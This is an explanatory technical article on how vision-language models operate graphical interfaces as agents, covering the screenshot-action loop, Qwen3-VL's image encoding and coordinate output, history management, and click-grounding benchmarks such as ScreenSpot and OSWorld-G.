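# Vision-language models as agents that operate graphical user interfaces

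## What a GUI agent is and what it is made of

A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, buttons, menus and text fields through which a person operates software. A GUI agent is a computer system that carries out a person's written instruction by repeatedly observing such an interface and acting on it with clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Since about 2023, most new GUI agents have been built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Ordinary software called a harness captures the screen, passes it to the model, executes the actions the model returns and keeps a record of earlier steps.

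The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word agent only for systems that work in a closed loop, where each action changes the interface and the system then observes the changed interface. By this definition, a chatbot that answers a question about a picture of a screen is not a GUI agent.

### The loop

One small task in Thunderbird, a free e-mail program, is to show mail from several accounts in a single inbox. Xie, Zhang and colleagues include this task in *OSWorld*, their 2024 benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop, and note that even human users have to search for the feature. In one version of the program it is under View > Folders > Unified, according to the Mozilla support thread *Unified IMAP Inbox*.

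An agent might do this as follows. The harness captures a screenshot of the main window and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model outputs a line of text such as `click(140, 52)`, where the two numbers are the screen coordinates of the word "View". The harness moves the pointer there and clicks, which opens a menu. The harness then captures a second screenshot, and the model outputs a click on "Folders". After a third screenshot, the model outputs a click on "Unified". The fourth screenshot shows the merged inbox in the left-hand pane, and the model outputs `DONE`, which ends the run.

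An agent's action space is the set of actions it may output. In OSWorld it covers everything a mouse and keyboard can do, plus the special actions `WAIT`, `DONE` and `FAIL`. The agent outputs `FAIL` when it judges a task impossible, as 30 of the 369 tasks are by design. A run also ends when the agent reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

Bai and colleagues write the loop as one line:

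$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (in the example, the current screenshot), $m_t$ is whatever the harness has kept from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the next action. The policy $\pi$ uses the first three to give each possible action a probability. The sign $\sim$ means that the system draws one action according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same task can differ.

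The agent needs the memory term $m_t$ because the current screen may not show how far a task has progressed. Suppose the user asks the agent to switch the unified inbox off and on again because the inbox has stopped updating. The main window looks the same before the first click and after the last one, so only the record of past steps distinguishes a finished job from one not yet begun. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, treat this as partial observability. The computer has a full state $s_t$, which includes the application's memory, files and network connections, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on that state. An action moves the computer to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with some randomness from network delays and slow rendering. At best, the agent can condition its choice on the whole history $(o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$, and $m_t$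 is usually a shortened version of that history.

The formula also leaves out time. Most agents choose each action from a screenshot taken before they began to reason, as *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out, so a click can be right for the old screen but wrong by the time the harness executes it. In the mail example, a pop-up that opens while the model is computing can put something else under the pointer.

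### The model inside the loop

A VLM has two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with constants, called parameters, that training adjusts until the output is useful.

The image encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A multiplication by a learned matrix turns the pixel values of patch $i$ into a vector $x_i$, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length. The encoder adds a further vector for the patch's place in the grid, without which the patches would be an unordered heap. A stack of layers follows, and each layer updates every patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches, an operation known as attention:

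$$\text{update}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(Qx_i \cdot Kx_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(Qx_i \cdot Kx_l / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors $Qx_i$ and $Kx_j$. Through training, the weight $w_{ij}$ becomes large when patch $j$ helps to interpret patch $i$. For example, the word "View" in a menu bar may spread over two or three patches. The vector for one of these patches initially encodes a few strokes of a letter. Some layers later, it also encodes information about the neighbouring letters and the row of similar words along the top of the window, so it differs from the vector for the same strokes in the body of an e-mail. The encoder outputs a list of such vectors, one for each patch or small group of patches.

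A language model processes text in a similar way. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector, and runs the vectors through attention layers in which a token cannot draw on later tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the parameters to lower $-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$, which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens $w_t$ that came next. An action such as `click(140, 52)` is also a sequence of tokens, so a language model can produce it in the same way as a sentence. A few further layers, called the connector, convert the image encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model can process alongside its text.

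Pre-training is training a model on a large, general body of data before training it for any particular job. Language models are pre-trained on web pages, books and program code, which nobody has to label because the next word serves as the correct answer. Fine-tuning, which is later training on examples of a specific job, starts from the pre-trained parameters instead of random ones. Pre-training helps agents because the web is full of manuals, help pages and forum answers. A model whose pre-training text included threads like the one on Thunderbird's unified inbox can assign a high probability to the View menu before anyone has trained it to operate Thunderbird.

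Text alone does not connect the word "settings" to a picture of a gear. Contrastive training on image-caption pairs does this, and OpenAI's CLIP, which the company trained on some 400 million pairs from the web and released in 2021, is the best-known example. The procedure takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. An image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $u_i$ and a text encoder turns caption $j$ into a vector $v_j$, each scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Training then lowers

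$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

together with the same expression with images and captions exchanged. The number $\tau$ controls how sharply the comparison separates near matches. Each image, in effect, has to pick out its own caption from all the captions in the batch. After many millions of such comparisons, pictures of gears lie near phrases about settings, and pictures of magnifying glasses near phrases about search. Many VLMs take their image encoder from training of this kind.

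Captions rarely give an object's position in the picture, so training on them helps an encoder identify objects more than locate them precisely. This may be part of why the models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 had trouble turning screenshots into precise click coordinates, though the benchmark was not designed to isolate the cause.

### What an agent can observe

A screenshot is the grid of pixels that a person would see, 1920 by 1080 in the OSWorld experiments. It is available for every program with a window, but it leaves out a good deal. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a screenshot that shows the word "Send" but not whether the word belongs to a working button or what should change when someone presses it.

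Much of that missing information is available in the accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls on the screen. Operating systems and browsers maintain it for screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a browser first converts a page's markup into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text, and then builds the accessibility tree from it. The browser also draws the page from the DOM. Each entry in the accessibility tree can have a name, a description, a role and a state. For a button on a comment form, the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* lists the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable", meaning that a user can reach the button from the keyboard.

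Desktop systems offer the same kind of information through macOS's Accessibility API and Windows UI Automation, including each control's position and the actions it supports. An agent can then ask the system to press a button directly instead of clicking a point on the screen. But application developers supply much of this information, and they do so unevenly. Liu and colleagues list custom-drawn canvases, remote desktops and image-only controls among the places where the accessibility tree is of little use, and elsewhere it may be out of date or wrong. Xie and colleagues found that the raw tree of a desktop usually ran to more than a million tokens, so they had to filter it heavily before a language model could process it.

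The screenshot and the tree both reflect the program state, which *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) defines as the files, application backends and DOM that hold the task's data. The DOM therefore both describes controls and stores data. An agent accesses program state by running code, such as a shell command, a database query or a short script that opens a spreadsheet file. *StateAct* describes the screenshot as a function of the state, $o = f(s)$, and notes that $f$ is not one-to-one, so different states can produce the same screenshot. A cell that displays 1,240 may contain that number or a formula that adds up to it, and rows may be hidden or out of view. No image model can recover such differences from a single screenshot that doesn't show them. An agent with a mouse can often find them by selecting the cell or scrolling, but this takes extra steps.

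In the mail example, the program state is stored in files on disk. One reply in the Thunderbird thread advises users whose unified view has broken to delete a subfolder and a file named `virtualfolders.dat` from the profile folder, where the program keeps its settings. OSWorld's scoring scripts judge most Thunderbird tasks by reading files in the same folder, so even an agent that works entirely from screenshots is scored on these tasks by the files it leaves. The scripts use the accessibility tree for things like an email that the agent was asked to draft but not send.

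### From recorded scripts to pre-trained models

People automated graphical interfaces long before vision-language models existed. From the 1990s on, companies used scripts that replayed recorded clicks at fixed coordinates, or that found controls by their exact names or their place in the page's structure. These scripts did well on repetitive, unchanging work. A moved button or a renamed text field could stop them, as Hu and colleagues recount, because nothing in the script represented what the button was for. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) adds that they were costly to maintain and did not carry over from one application to another. The problem arises in everyday programs such as Thunderbird. When the user mar16cha asked for help in *I cannot find Unified Inbox anywhere in my Thunderbird mailbox*, a reply pointed to a header bar at the top of the folder pane. A script that expects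 the feature under the View menu could not follow that advice.

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents learned to complete web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites. The researchers stored the web traffic so that every agent would see the same pages offline. They trained the agents with behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce a person's actions, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a reward when the task succeeds. According to *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023), the model was a convolutional network (an older design for processing images) that took in both the pixels and the page's structure.

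These agents could learn a range of tasks, but they started with almost no knowledge of the world, which made reinforcement learning slow. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step and needs eight correct ones in a row, random trial will succeed about once in a hundred million attempts, and until it succeeds there is no reward to learn from. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, described this problem for tasks such as booking flights, where a single mistake spoils the whole sequence. They extracted rough outlines from human demonstrations ("click on a text box, then enter some text") and let the agent explore only within them. Other later systems used networks designed for the DOM and limited the agent to clicking on page elements and typing predetermined text. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents of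 this period, which were small networks in small synthetic environments, often overfitted to particular layouts or page structures and could not follow complex instructions.

Pre-trained language models, fine-tuned on demonstrations, needed less practice than the specialised DOM networks and overtook them on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks that grew out of World of Bits. *From Pixels to UI Actions* then introduced Pix2Act, a model that works from pixels instead of the DOM. From 2023 on, general VLMs such as GPT-4V, Gemini and Qwen-VL brought knowledge of text, icons and page layout from their pre-training, and could make a reasonable attempt at interfaces they had not been trained on. Early results on whole desktop tasks were still poor. In OSWorld's first tests, the best agent completed 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. ByteDance's UI-TARS, a VLM trained specifically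 to operate interfaces, later reached 42.5%. By mid-2026, researchers were testing agents on a successor, OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks can take hundreds of steps.

There are three competing views on what a GUI agent should work from. The screenshot-only view is that the agent should see only screenshots and act by mouse, keyboard or touch, since any program a person can operate allows at least that much. The second view is that it should also get the interface's structure, through the accessibility tree or the DOM, so that it can choose a named control with a known state instead of a patch of pixels. The code-first view is that it should read and change the program state directly, and use the screen only for what code cannot reach.

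## From a screenshot and an instruction to an action

Under all three views, the model outputs a short text that names an action, but the input differs. A screenshot needs the most preparation, because an accessibility tree or the result of a shell command is already text. Qwen3-VL, a family of VLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because anyone can download its parameters and the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its components. Alibaba has since released newer models, most recently Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

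Suppose Thunderbird fills a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the user wants to open the settings of a mail account. The gear icon that opens them is 24 pixels square, and its centre is 983 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 324 from the top. The model has to produce text that leads to a click on the icon.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Before the model runs, ordinary code resizes the screenshot so that both sides are multiples of 32 pixels. This is necessary because Qwen3-VL's image encoder works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and its connector later merges each block of two by two patches into one vector. The language model receives each vector as a visual token, which represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The screenshot's width of 1920 is already a multiple of 32 (60 × 32), but its height of 1080 is not, so the code stretches the height slightly to 1088 (34 × 32). The encoder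 then processes 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches, and the language model receives 60 × 34 = 2,040 visual tokens.

The grid does not depend on what is on the screen. A boundary between columns of visual tokens runs through the right edge of the gear icon, and a boundary between rows runs through its upper part, so the icon spans four visual tokens.

The encoder is SigLIP 2, a vision transformer that Google trained on images and their captions. The Qwen team continued training it from its published parameters, using images of many sizes. The default version has about 400 million parameters, and the two smallest Qwen3-VL models use one with 300 million. SigLIP 2 learned one position vector for each place in a fixed-size grid. Since a screenshot has a different grid, Qwen3-VL interpolates between these vectors to get vectors for the new places. Attention then combines the pieces of the gear, as it combines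 the letters of a word.

The connector is a small network of two matrix multiplications:

$$v = W_2\,\sigma\!\left(W_1\,[z_1; z_2; z_3; z_4]\right)$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the vectors of four neighbouring patches, joined end to end. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that the network applies to each number. The result $v$ has the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for words. The connector replaces four patch vectors with one, which cuts the number of vectors to a quarter.

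Qwen3-VL also gives the language model some of the image encoder's intermediate results, through a mechanism called DeepStack, because the encoder's last layer may have lost fine detail that earlier layers still held. DeepStack takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder, passes each set through its own connector, and adds the results to the visual tokens' vectors in the first three layers of the language model. Adding to existing vectors keeps the sequence the same length.

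Alibaba dropped DeepStack in the next generation, Qwen3.5, with no obvious loss in performance. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (Bazi, Al Rahhal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two generations on questions about pairs of aerial photographs. Among models with about two billion parameters, Qwen3.5 answered 70.9% correctly on one test set and Qwen3-VL 65.4%. On the other test set the gap was less than one point, and at four billion parameters it was small on both. The generations also differ in their language models and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of DeepStack. The test images were also unlike screenshots, since aerial photographs of 512 by 512 pixels contain nothing like a toolbar full of small icons.

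### What a larger screen costs

The number of visual tokens grows with the area of the image. A screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels produces 120 × 68 = 8,160 tokens, four times as many as the smaller screen. A layer that compares every token with every other then makes about 16 times as many comparisons among the visual tokens, so developers often limit their number.

If the limit is about 2,040 tokens, the code has to halve the larger screenshot's width and height before the encoder runs. A 24-pixel gear icon shrinks to 12 pixels, which is less than the width of one patch, and covers 14% of the area of a visual token instead of 56%. Its teeth may blur into a plain dot, and later stages of the model cannot restore them. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of recent models built to predict clicks quickly, which shrink large screenshots to save time.

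The loss also depends on the desktop's scaling setting. Many people run a 3840 by 2160 screen at 200% scaling, so the system draws the same icon 48 pixels wide. Halving the screenshot's width and height brings the icon back to 24 pixels, so the model loses no detail compared with the smaller screen.

### One sequence for words and image

The harness's text and the visual tokens now form a single sequence. A typical sequence contains a description of the allowed actions, then the user's instruction, then the visual tokens between two markers that show where the image begins and ends. The language model applies the same layers to the text and visual tokens.

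If a screenshot's visual tokens were numbered in a single sequence, a token only one row below another would be 60 places after it. Qwen models therefore give each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. *Qwen-3D* (2026) describes the version used in Qwen2.5-VL, the generation before Qwen3-VL. A text token's three numbers are equal, and they rise by one with each successive text token. For a still image, the time number stays constant while the other two follow the row and column. Later text continues from the highest number so far.

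For example, if 200 text tokens come before the screenshot, they take positions 0 to 199. The visual token that contains most of the gear is in the 31st column and the 11th row, so its time, height and width numbers are (200, 210, 230). The screenshot's highest number is 259, so the next text token gets 260 for all three.

These numbers affect the model through rotary position encoding. The method takes the vectors $Qx_i$ and $Kx_j$ from the attention formula, splits each into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. One pair then contributes

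$$|q|\,|k|\cos\left(\phi + \omega\,(p_i - p_j)\right)$$

to the attention score, where $q$ and $k$ are the two arrows, $\phi$ is the angle between them before the turn, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the positions, and $\omega$ is the speed at which this pair turns. Only the difference between the positions matters, so the model can learn relations such as "one row below" that hold anywhere on the screen. Some pairs turn with the time number, some with height and some with width. Fast-turning pairs separate close neighbours, and slow-turning ones separate distant places.

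Qwen2.5-VL gave each of the three dimensions (time, height and width) its own block of pairs, which divided the fast and slow pairs unevenly. Qwen3-VL interleaves the dimensions, so height and width each get both fast and slow pairs. The Qwen team says it made this change to improve performance on long videos. Whether it also helps the model find a button in a single screenshot is an open question.

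Attention then relates the instruction to the image. A token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the instruction comes first, the vectors for the gear can take in information from the words "account settings". If the screenshot comes first, the image's vectors don't depend on the instruction, and only later tokens can match them to it. In either order, the last token of the input can draw on everything before it, and the model uses its vector in the last layer to compute the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

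*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) gives a rough estimate of where in the network a model combines image and question. The researchers made a Qwen2.5-VL model answer questions about images from the vectors of an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Almost every answer was wrong before layer 18, and accuracy rose sharply after it. They conclude that the model has combined the two by then. It may do so earlier, because a layer's vectors can already contain the answer in a form that the output step cannot yet decode.

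### Other ways of joining image and language

Small projection networks like Qwen3-VL's are the most common type of connector in recent open-weight models. Connector types differ in what they pass to the language model and in which parts developers freeze, meaning their parameters don't change during training.

| Design | What reaches the language model | What training changes | What stays frozen |
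|---|---|---|---|
| Projection network (Qwen3-VL) | One vector per 32-pixel square | The connector alone, then the whole model | Encoder and language model, during the first stage only |
| Q-Former (BLIP-2) | A fixed number of vectors, 32 in BLIP-2 | The Q-Former and a projection layer | Encoder and language model |
| Cross-attention (Flamingo) | Image vectors, through extra layers outside the text sequence | The extra layers and a compressor | Encoder and language model |
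| No separate encoder (Fuyu) | One vector per patch, straight from the pixels | The whole model | Nothing |

The projection network keeps every visual token tied to a particular square of the screen, which suits a model that has to click. The Qwen team first trained this network alone on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition, then trained the whole model on about two trillion more. An untrained projection network outputs noise, and the language model's parameters would adapt to that noise if both were trained together from the start.

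A Q-Former, which Salesforce introduced with its BLIP-2 model in 2023, starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called queries. Each query uses attention to gather information from all the patch vectors, so the output is the same length for a thumbnail as for a large screenshot. This takes little compute, but it represents a 1920 by 1080 screen with 32 vectors, where Qwen3-VL uses 2,040, and none of the 32 is tied to a particular place on the screen.

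Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MELLON*, describe a web agent they built this way in 2023 for WebShop, a simulated online shop. They froze the encoder and the language model. When they trained the projection layer on pairs of images and text, the model learned to use the images but reasoned less well and often produced invalid actions. They then trained the Q-Former and the projection layer on observations paired with successful actions, and task completion accuracy rose by 9.26% after one pass through the data. In WebShop an agent either types a search or picks a button by name, so it doesn't need to locate anything on the screen. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a Q-Former would preserve the position of a 24-pixel gear icon.

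With cross-attention, the image never enters the text sequence. Developers add layers to the language model in which each text token computes attention weights over the image vectors and adds their weighted average to its own vector. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) is the classic example. With 100 text tokens and 8,160 image vectors, such a layer makes 816,000 comparisons, while a layer that handles them all in one causal sequence makes about 34 million. High-resolution images therefore require less computation with cross-attention, which is why CogAgent, an early VLM for operating interfaces, used it. *Towards GUI Agents* (Kumbhar, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes CogAgent's image encoder as having two branches. The drawback of cross-attention is that the language model's layers do not update the image vectors, which stay as the encoder left them.

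The last design has no separate image encoder. Fuyu-8B, which the American start-up Adept released in 2023 with software agents in mind, cuts the image into patches of 30 by 30 pixels and multiplies each by a single matrix before passing it to the language model. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot gives 64 × 36 = 2,304 vectors. The language model has to learn all the visual processing itself, starting with the edges of letters, so its developers cannot freeze its weights during training.

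*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) argues that joining a ready-made encoder to a frozen language model with a thin connector loses too much of the raw signal, and it favours closer integration. This criticism only partly applies to Qwen3-VL, because its training updates every part of the model after the first stage.

Terminology in this area is unreliable. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* classes LLaVA, an influential model with a projection network, as "late fusion", while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) calls it "early fusion". Alibaba describes Qwen3.5 as a native vision-language model, but it has an image encoder and a connector. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), "native" here means that Alibaba trained the model on mixed text, images and video instead of adding vision to a finished text model.

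### The action as text

With the gear's position encoded in its vectors, the model starts to write. Many models write some reasoning first, such as a sentence noting that the account settings are behind the gear. Then comes the action, in whatever format the prompt or the training prescribes:

`{"action": "click", "coordinate": [512, 300]}`

Qwen3-VL gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model writes 512 as three tokens, each of which takes a separate pass through the language model. On a screen 1920 pixels wide, the first digit of a three-digit horizontal coordinate narrows the click to a band 192 pixels wide, the second to about 19 pixels and the third to about 2. If the third digit is off by one, the click still lands well inside the gear, but the same error in the second digit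 moves it about 19 pixels sideways and it misses.

Such a slip can happen even when the correct digit is the most probable one, because the system draws each token at random according to the probabilities. For Qwen4's reasoning mode, Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model locally, recommends the common practice of drawing only from the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. A wrong digit is then impossible if the right one has a probability of at least 95%, but still possible if the right one has 90%.

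A model that writes from left to right cannot change a digit once it has written it. Kumbhar and colleagues instead tested a diffusion language model, which starts with every token of the answer hidden and fills them all in over several rounds, hiding the least certain ones again after each round. Its answers look like `lclick [42,180,120,250]`, where the four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the target's rectangle on the same 0 to 1000 scale. The centre is (81, 215), or pixel (156, 232) on the 1920 by 1080 screen. The best version scored up to 15 points below models that write from left to right, though it had far less training on interfaces.

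Writing click coordinates as digits also takes time. Tian and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per target for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, against 0.32 seconds for their own model of the same size, which gets the click position from scores on the visual tokens instead of writing it out.

The harness then parses the text. It finds the action, checks that its name is on the list and that it has the values it needs, and converts the coordinates to pixels by multiplying by the width $W$ and height $H$ of the screen:

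$$x_{\text{px}} = \frac{512}{1000}\times 1920 \approx 983, \qquad y_{\text{px}} = \frac{300}{1000}\times 1080 = 324$$

Because the scale is relative, the harness can place the click without accounting for how the code resized the image. Qwen2.5-VL used pixel positions in the resized image, so the harness had to undo the resizing. A developer who switches models has to check which convention the new model uses. If the harness treated (512, 300) as pixels, the click would land 471 pixels to the left of the gear.

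On the 3840-pixel screen, one step of the scale is 3.84 pixels horizontally. Rounding to the nearest step moves the click by at most 1.92 pixels, which hardly matters for a control 24 pixels wide. Shrinking the screenshot to fit the token limit is far more likely to cause missed clicks on small targets than rounding the coordinates.

### From text to a click

The list of actions in the prompt determines what an agent can do. The MAI-UI team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives the full list for Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent, a model trained for phones, desktops and browsers. The list is fairly typical. Its GUI actions are `click`, `double_click`, `long_press`, `type`, `open` (for starting an app), `drag`, `system_button` (for back, home, menu and enter) and `wait`. It has no separate scroll action, but dragging scrolls on a touch screen. `terminate` ends the task with an answer and a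 status of success or failure, much like `DONE` and `FAIL` in OSWorld.

Three other actions work outside the graphical interface. `cli_command` runs a shell command, `api_call` calls an outside service, and `ask_user` asks the user for missing information or confirmation, for example before a payment.

On a desktop, a small service inside the virtual machine receives each action and converts GUI actions into native input events, like those from a physical mouse or keyboard. The operating system moves the pointer to (983, 324), reports a button press and release there, and passes these events to the window at that point. Thunderbird receives an ordinary click and opens the settings. On a phone, the same `click` becomes a tap.

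The service runs shell commands directly, without opening a terminal window, and returns their output and any error message to the model as text, together with a new screenshot. The run continues even if a command fails or takes too long, so the model can read the error message and try something else.

The model may also output several actions at once. In the MAI-UI team's notation, the output at step $t$ is a sequence $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_t^{(1)}, \ldots, a_t^{(K_t)})$, which the harness executes in order before it captures the next screenshot. For example, the model can fill in a login form by clicking the first field, typing the user name, clicking the second field and typing the password in one output, which saves three rounds of capturing and processing a screenshot. In desktop tasks, more than 40% of Qwen-UI-Agent's outputs contain several actions. However, the model chooses the later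 actions without seeing the effects of the earlier ones. If an autocomplete list opens over the second field, the second click lands on the list.

### What remains of earlier steps

After the click, the harness captures a new screenshot and the process repeats, now with a history of earlier steps. In Qwen-UI-Agent, the full history includes the model's reasoning, observations and actions at each step. The simplest approach is to keep all of it in the sequence.

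Screenshots use many tokens. Qwen3-VL has a context of 262,144 tokens, enough for 128 screenshots of the smaller screen at 2,040 tokens each, or 32 of the larger one at full resolution, before counting any text. Some tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take more steps than that. Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts 1,048,576 tokens, enough for about 514 screenshots of the smaller screen.

To make such lengths affordable, newer Qwen models have changed the language model's attention. According to *Ovis-Embedding*, Qwen3.5 uses three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention, so its version with 24 layers has 18 of the first kind and 6 of the second. A linear-attention layer does not compare each new token with all the earlier ones. It keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it with every token. In its basic form, the method that Qwen3.5 uses, DeltaNet, does this as follows:

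$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The vector $k_t$ acts as a label for the content $v_t$. The term in brackets is the difference between the new content and what the matrix already returns for that label, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of that difference to write to the matrix. A later token reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query vector. The computation per token stays the same as the sequence grows, but a matrix of fixed size cannot hold every detail of hundreds of screenshots. The occasional full-attention layers let the model look up an exact detail, such as a number in a table 50 steps back. Qwen4 combines linear attention with sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens.

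Other developers discard old screenshots and keep the text. A screenshot takes up 2,040 tokens, while the action that followed it may take 20 and the reasoning about a hundred. Qwen-UI-Agent is trained this way. The MAI-UI team cuts each recorded task into windows of five steps, with neighbouring windows overlapping by one step. The model receives the screenshots within a window and only the text from earlier steps. A task of 21 steps makes five windows with 25 screenshots. If every step were a separate training example with its last five screenshots attached, the total would be 95.

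The text record is often enough, for example when the agent switches the unified inbox off and on again. It is not enough when the agent needs something it saw that isn't in that record, such as an order number on a page it has left. The model's earlier reasoning may include such details, so it matters whether the harness keeps it. According to Unsloth's guide, Qwen4 keeps its reasoning from one turn to the next by default.

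Discarding screenshots also forces the system to repeat some computation. Systems that run language models store the intermediate results for the beginning of a sequence and reuse them at the next step, which saves most of the computation as long as that beginning stays the same. Removing an old screenshot changes the sequence from that point on, so the system has to process the rest again. Some harnesses remove old screenshots several at a time so that this happens less often.

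On very long tasks, even the text becomes too long, and the harness may have a model condense the older steps into a short summary. The summary replaces the original record, so any detail it omits is no longer in the model's input. If the agent later needs an omitted order number, it has to find the page again.

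## Finding the right control on the screen

To open the account settings, the model had to turn those words into a position on a gear icon 24 pixels wide. Researchers call this step grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. They often test it separately from the rest of an agent's work because a program can score it. A test item has one screenshot, one instruction and a rectangle that a person has drawn around the right control. The model gives one click, and the score over $N$ items is the point-in-box accuracy:

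$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i\right]$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ is the click on item $i$ and $B_i$ is the rectangle. The term in the sum is 1 if the click falls inside $B_i$ and 0 otherwise. When a model outputs a rectangle instead of a point, testers use its centre as the click. Some studies are stricter. Kumbhar and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the type of action also matches, so a hover over the correct button is a miss when the required action is a click.

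### Four tests

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScreenSpot, a test with 1,272 instructions on more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, scored 16.2%. The paper's model, also called SeeClick, scored 53.4% after training on about a million examples, mostly from interfaces. Every model tested scored lower on icons than on text. On desktop screenshots, SeeClick hit 72.2% of the text targets and 30.0% of the icons and other widgets. A model can match a text label to the words of the instruction, but it has to know what an icon means.

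Some of ScreenSpot's labels were wrong and some of its instructions were ambiguous. ScreenSpot-V2 has the same number of items, with these problems corrected by hand, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). The best models now score above 90% on both versions, so neither version distinguishes well between them.

In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) objected that many ScreenSpot images were crops of a full screen, which makes the targets look large. They asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB to work as usual with a capture tool running in the background. When someone pressed a shortcut key, the tool froze the screen, and the person drew a rectangle around the target and wrote the instruction on the spot. This produced 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot,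 from 23 applications and three operating systems. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, against 2.01% in ScreenSpot.

Screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro can be as large as 5120 by 2880 pixels (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). The capture team switched off display scaling, so targets appear smaller than they do for people who run large monitors at 200%. In the first results, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9% overall, with 28.1% on text and 4.0% on icons.

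OSWorld-G was built by some of the researchers who made OSWorld. It sorts desktop test items by the skill they require, such as matching text, recognising an element, understanding the layout or placing the pointer very precisely. It also has refusal items, where the model should decline to click. Of its 564 items, 510 have a rectangular target and need a click. OSWorld-G has two versions, one with the original annotations and one with refined annotations. In one study, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.0% on the original version and 71.9% on the refined one, so two published OSWorld-G scores may not be comparable.

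### Writing a position or scoring the picture

Most models write the click's coordinates as text, and training usually compares that text with a single annotated point. On Qwen3-VL's scale from 0 to 1000, any horizontal value from 506 to 518 combined with any vertical value from 289 to 311 lands on the gear. That makes 299 correct answers, but training rewards only one. The training loss also weights every digit equally, although a wrong first digit moves the click much further than a wrong last one.

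*GUI-Actor* (2025), from Microsoft and two universities, replaces the digits with a score for every visual token. The model writes a special token where the coordinates would have been. A small added network turns that token's final vector into a vector $z$, and turns the vector of each visual token $i$ into a vector $z_i$. The score is then

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(z \cdot z_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

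where $d$ is the length of the vectors. In training, every visual token that overlaps the correct rectangle gets an equal share of the target probability, and all others get zero. The gear overlaps four visual tokens, so each should get a quarter.

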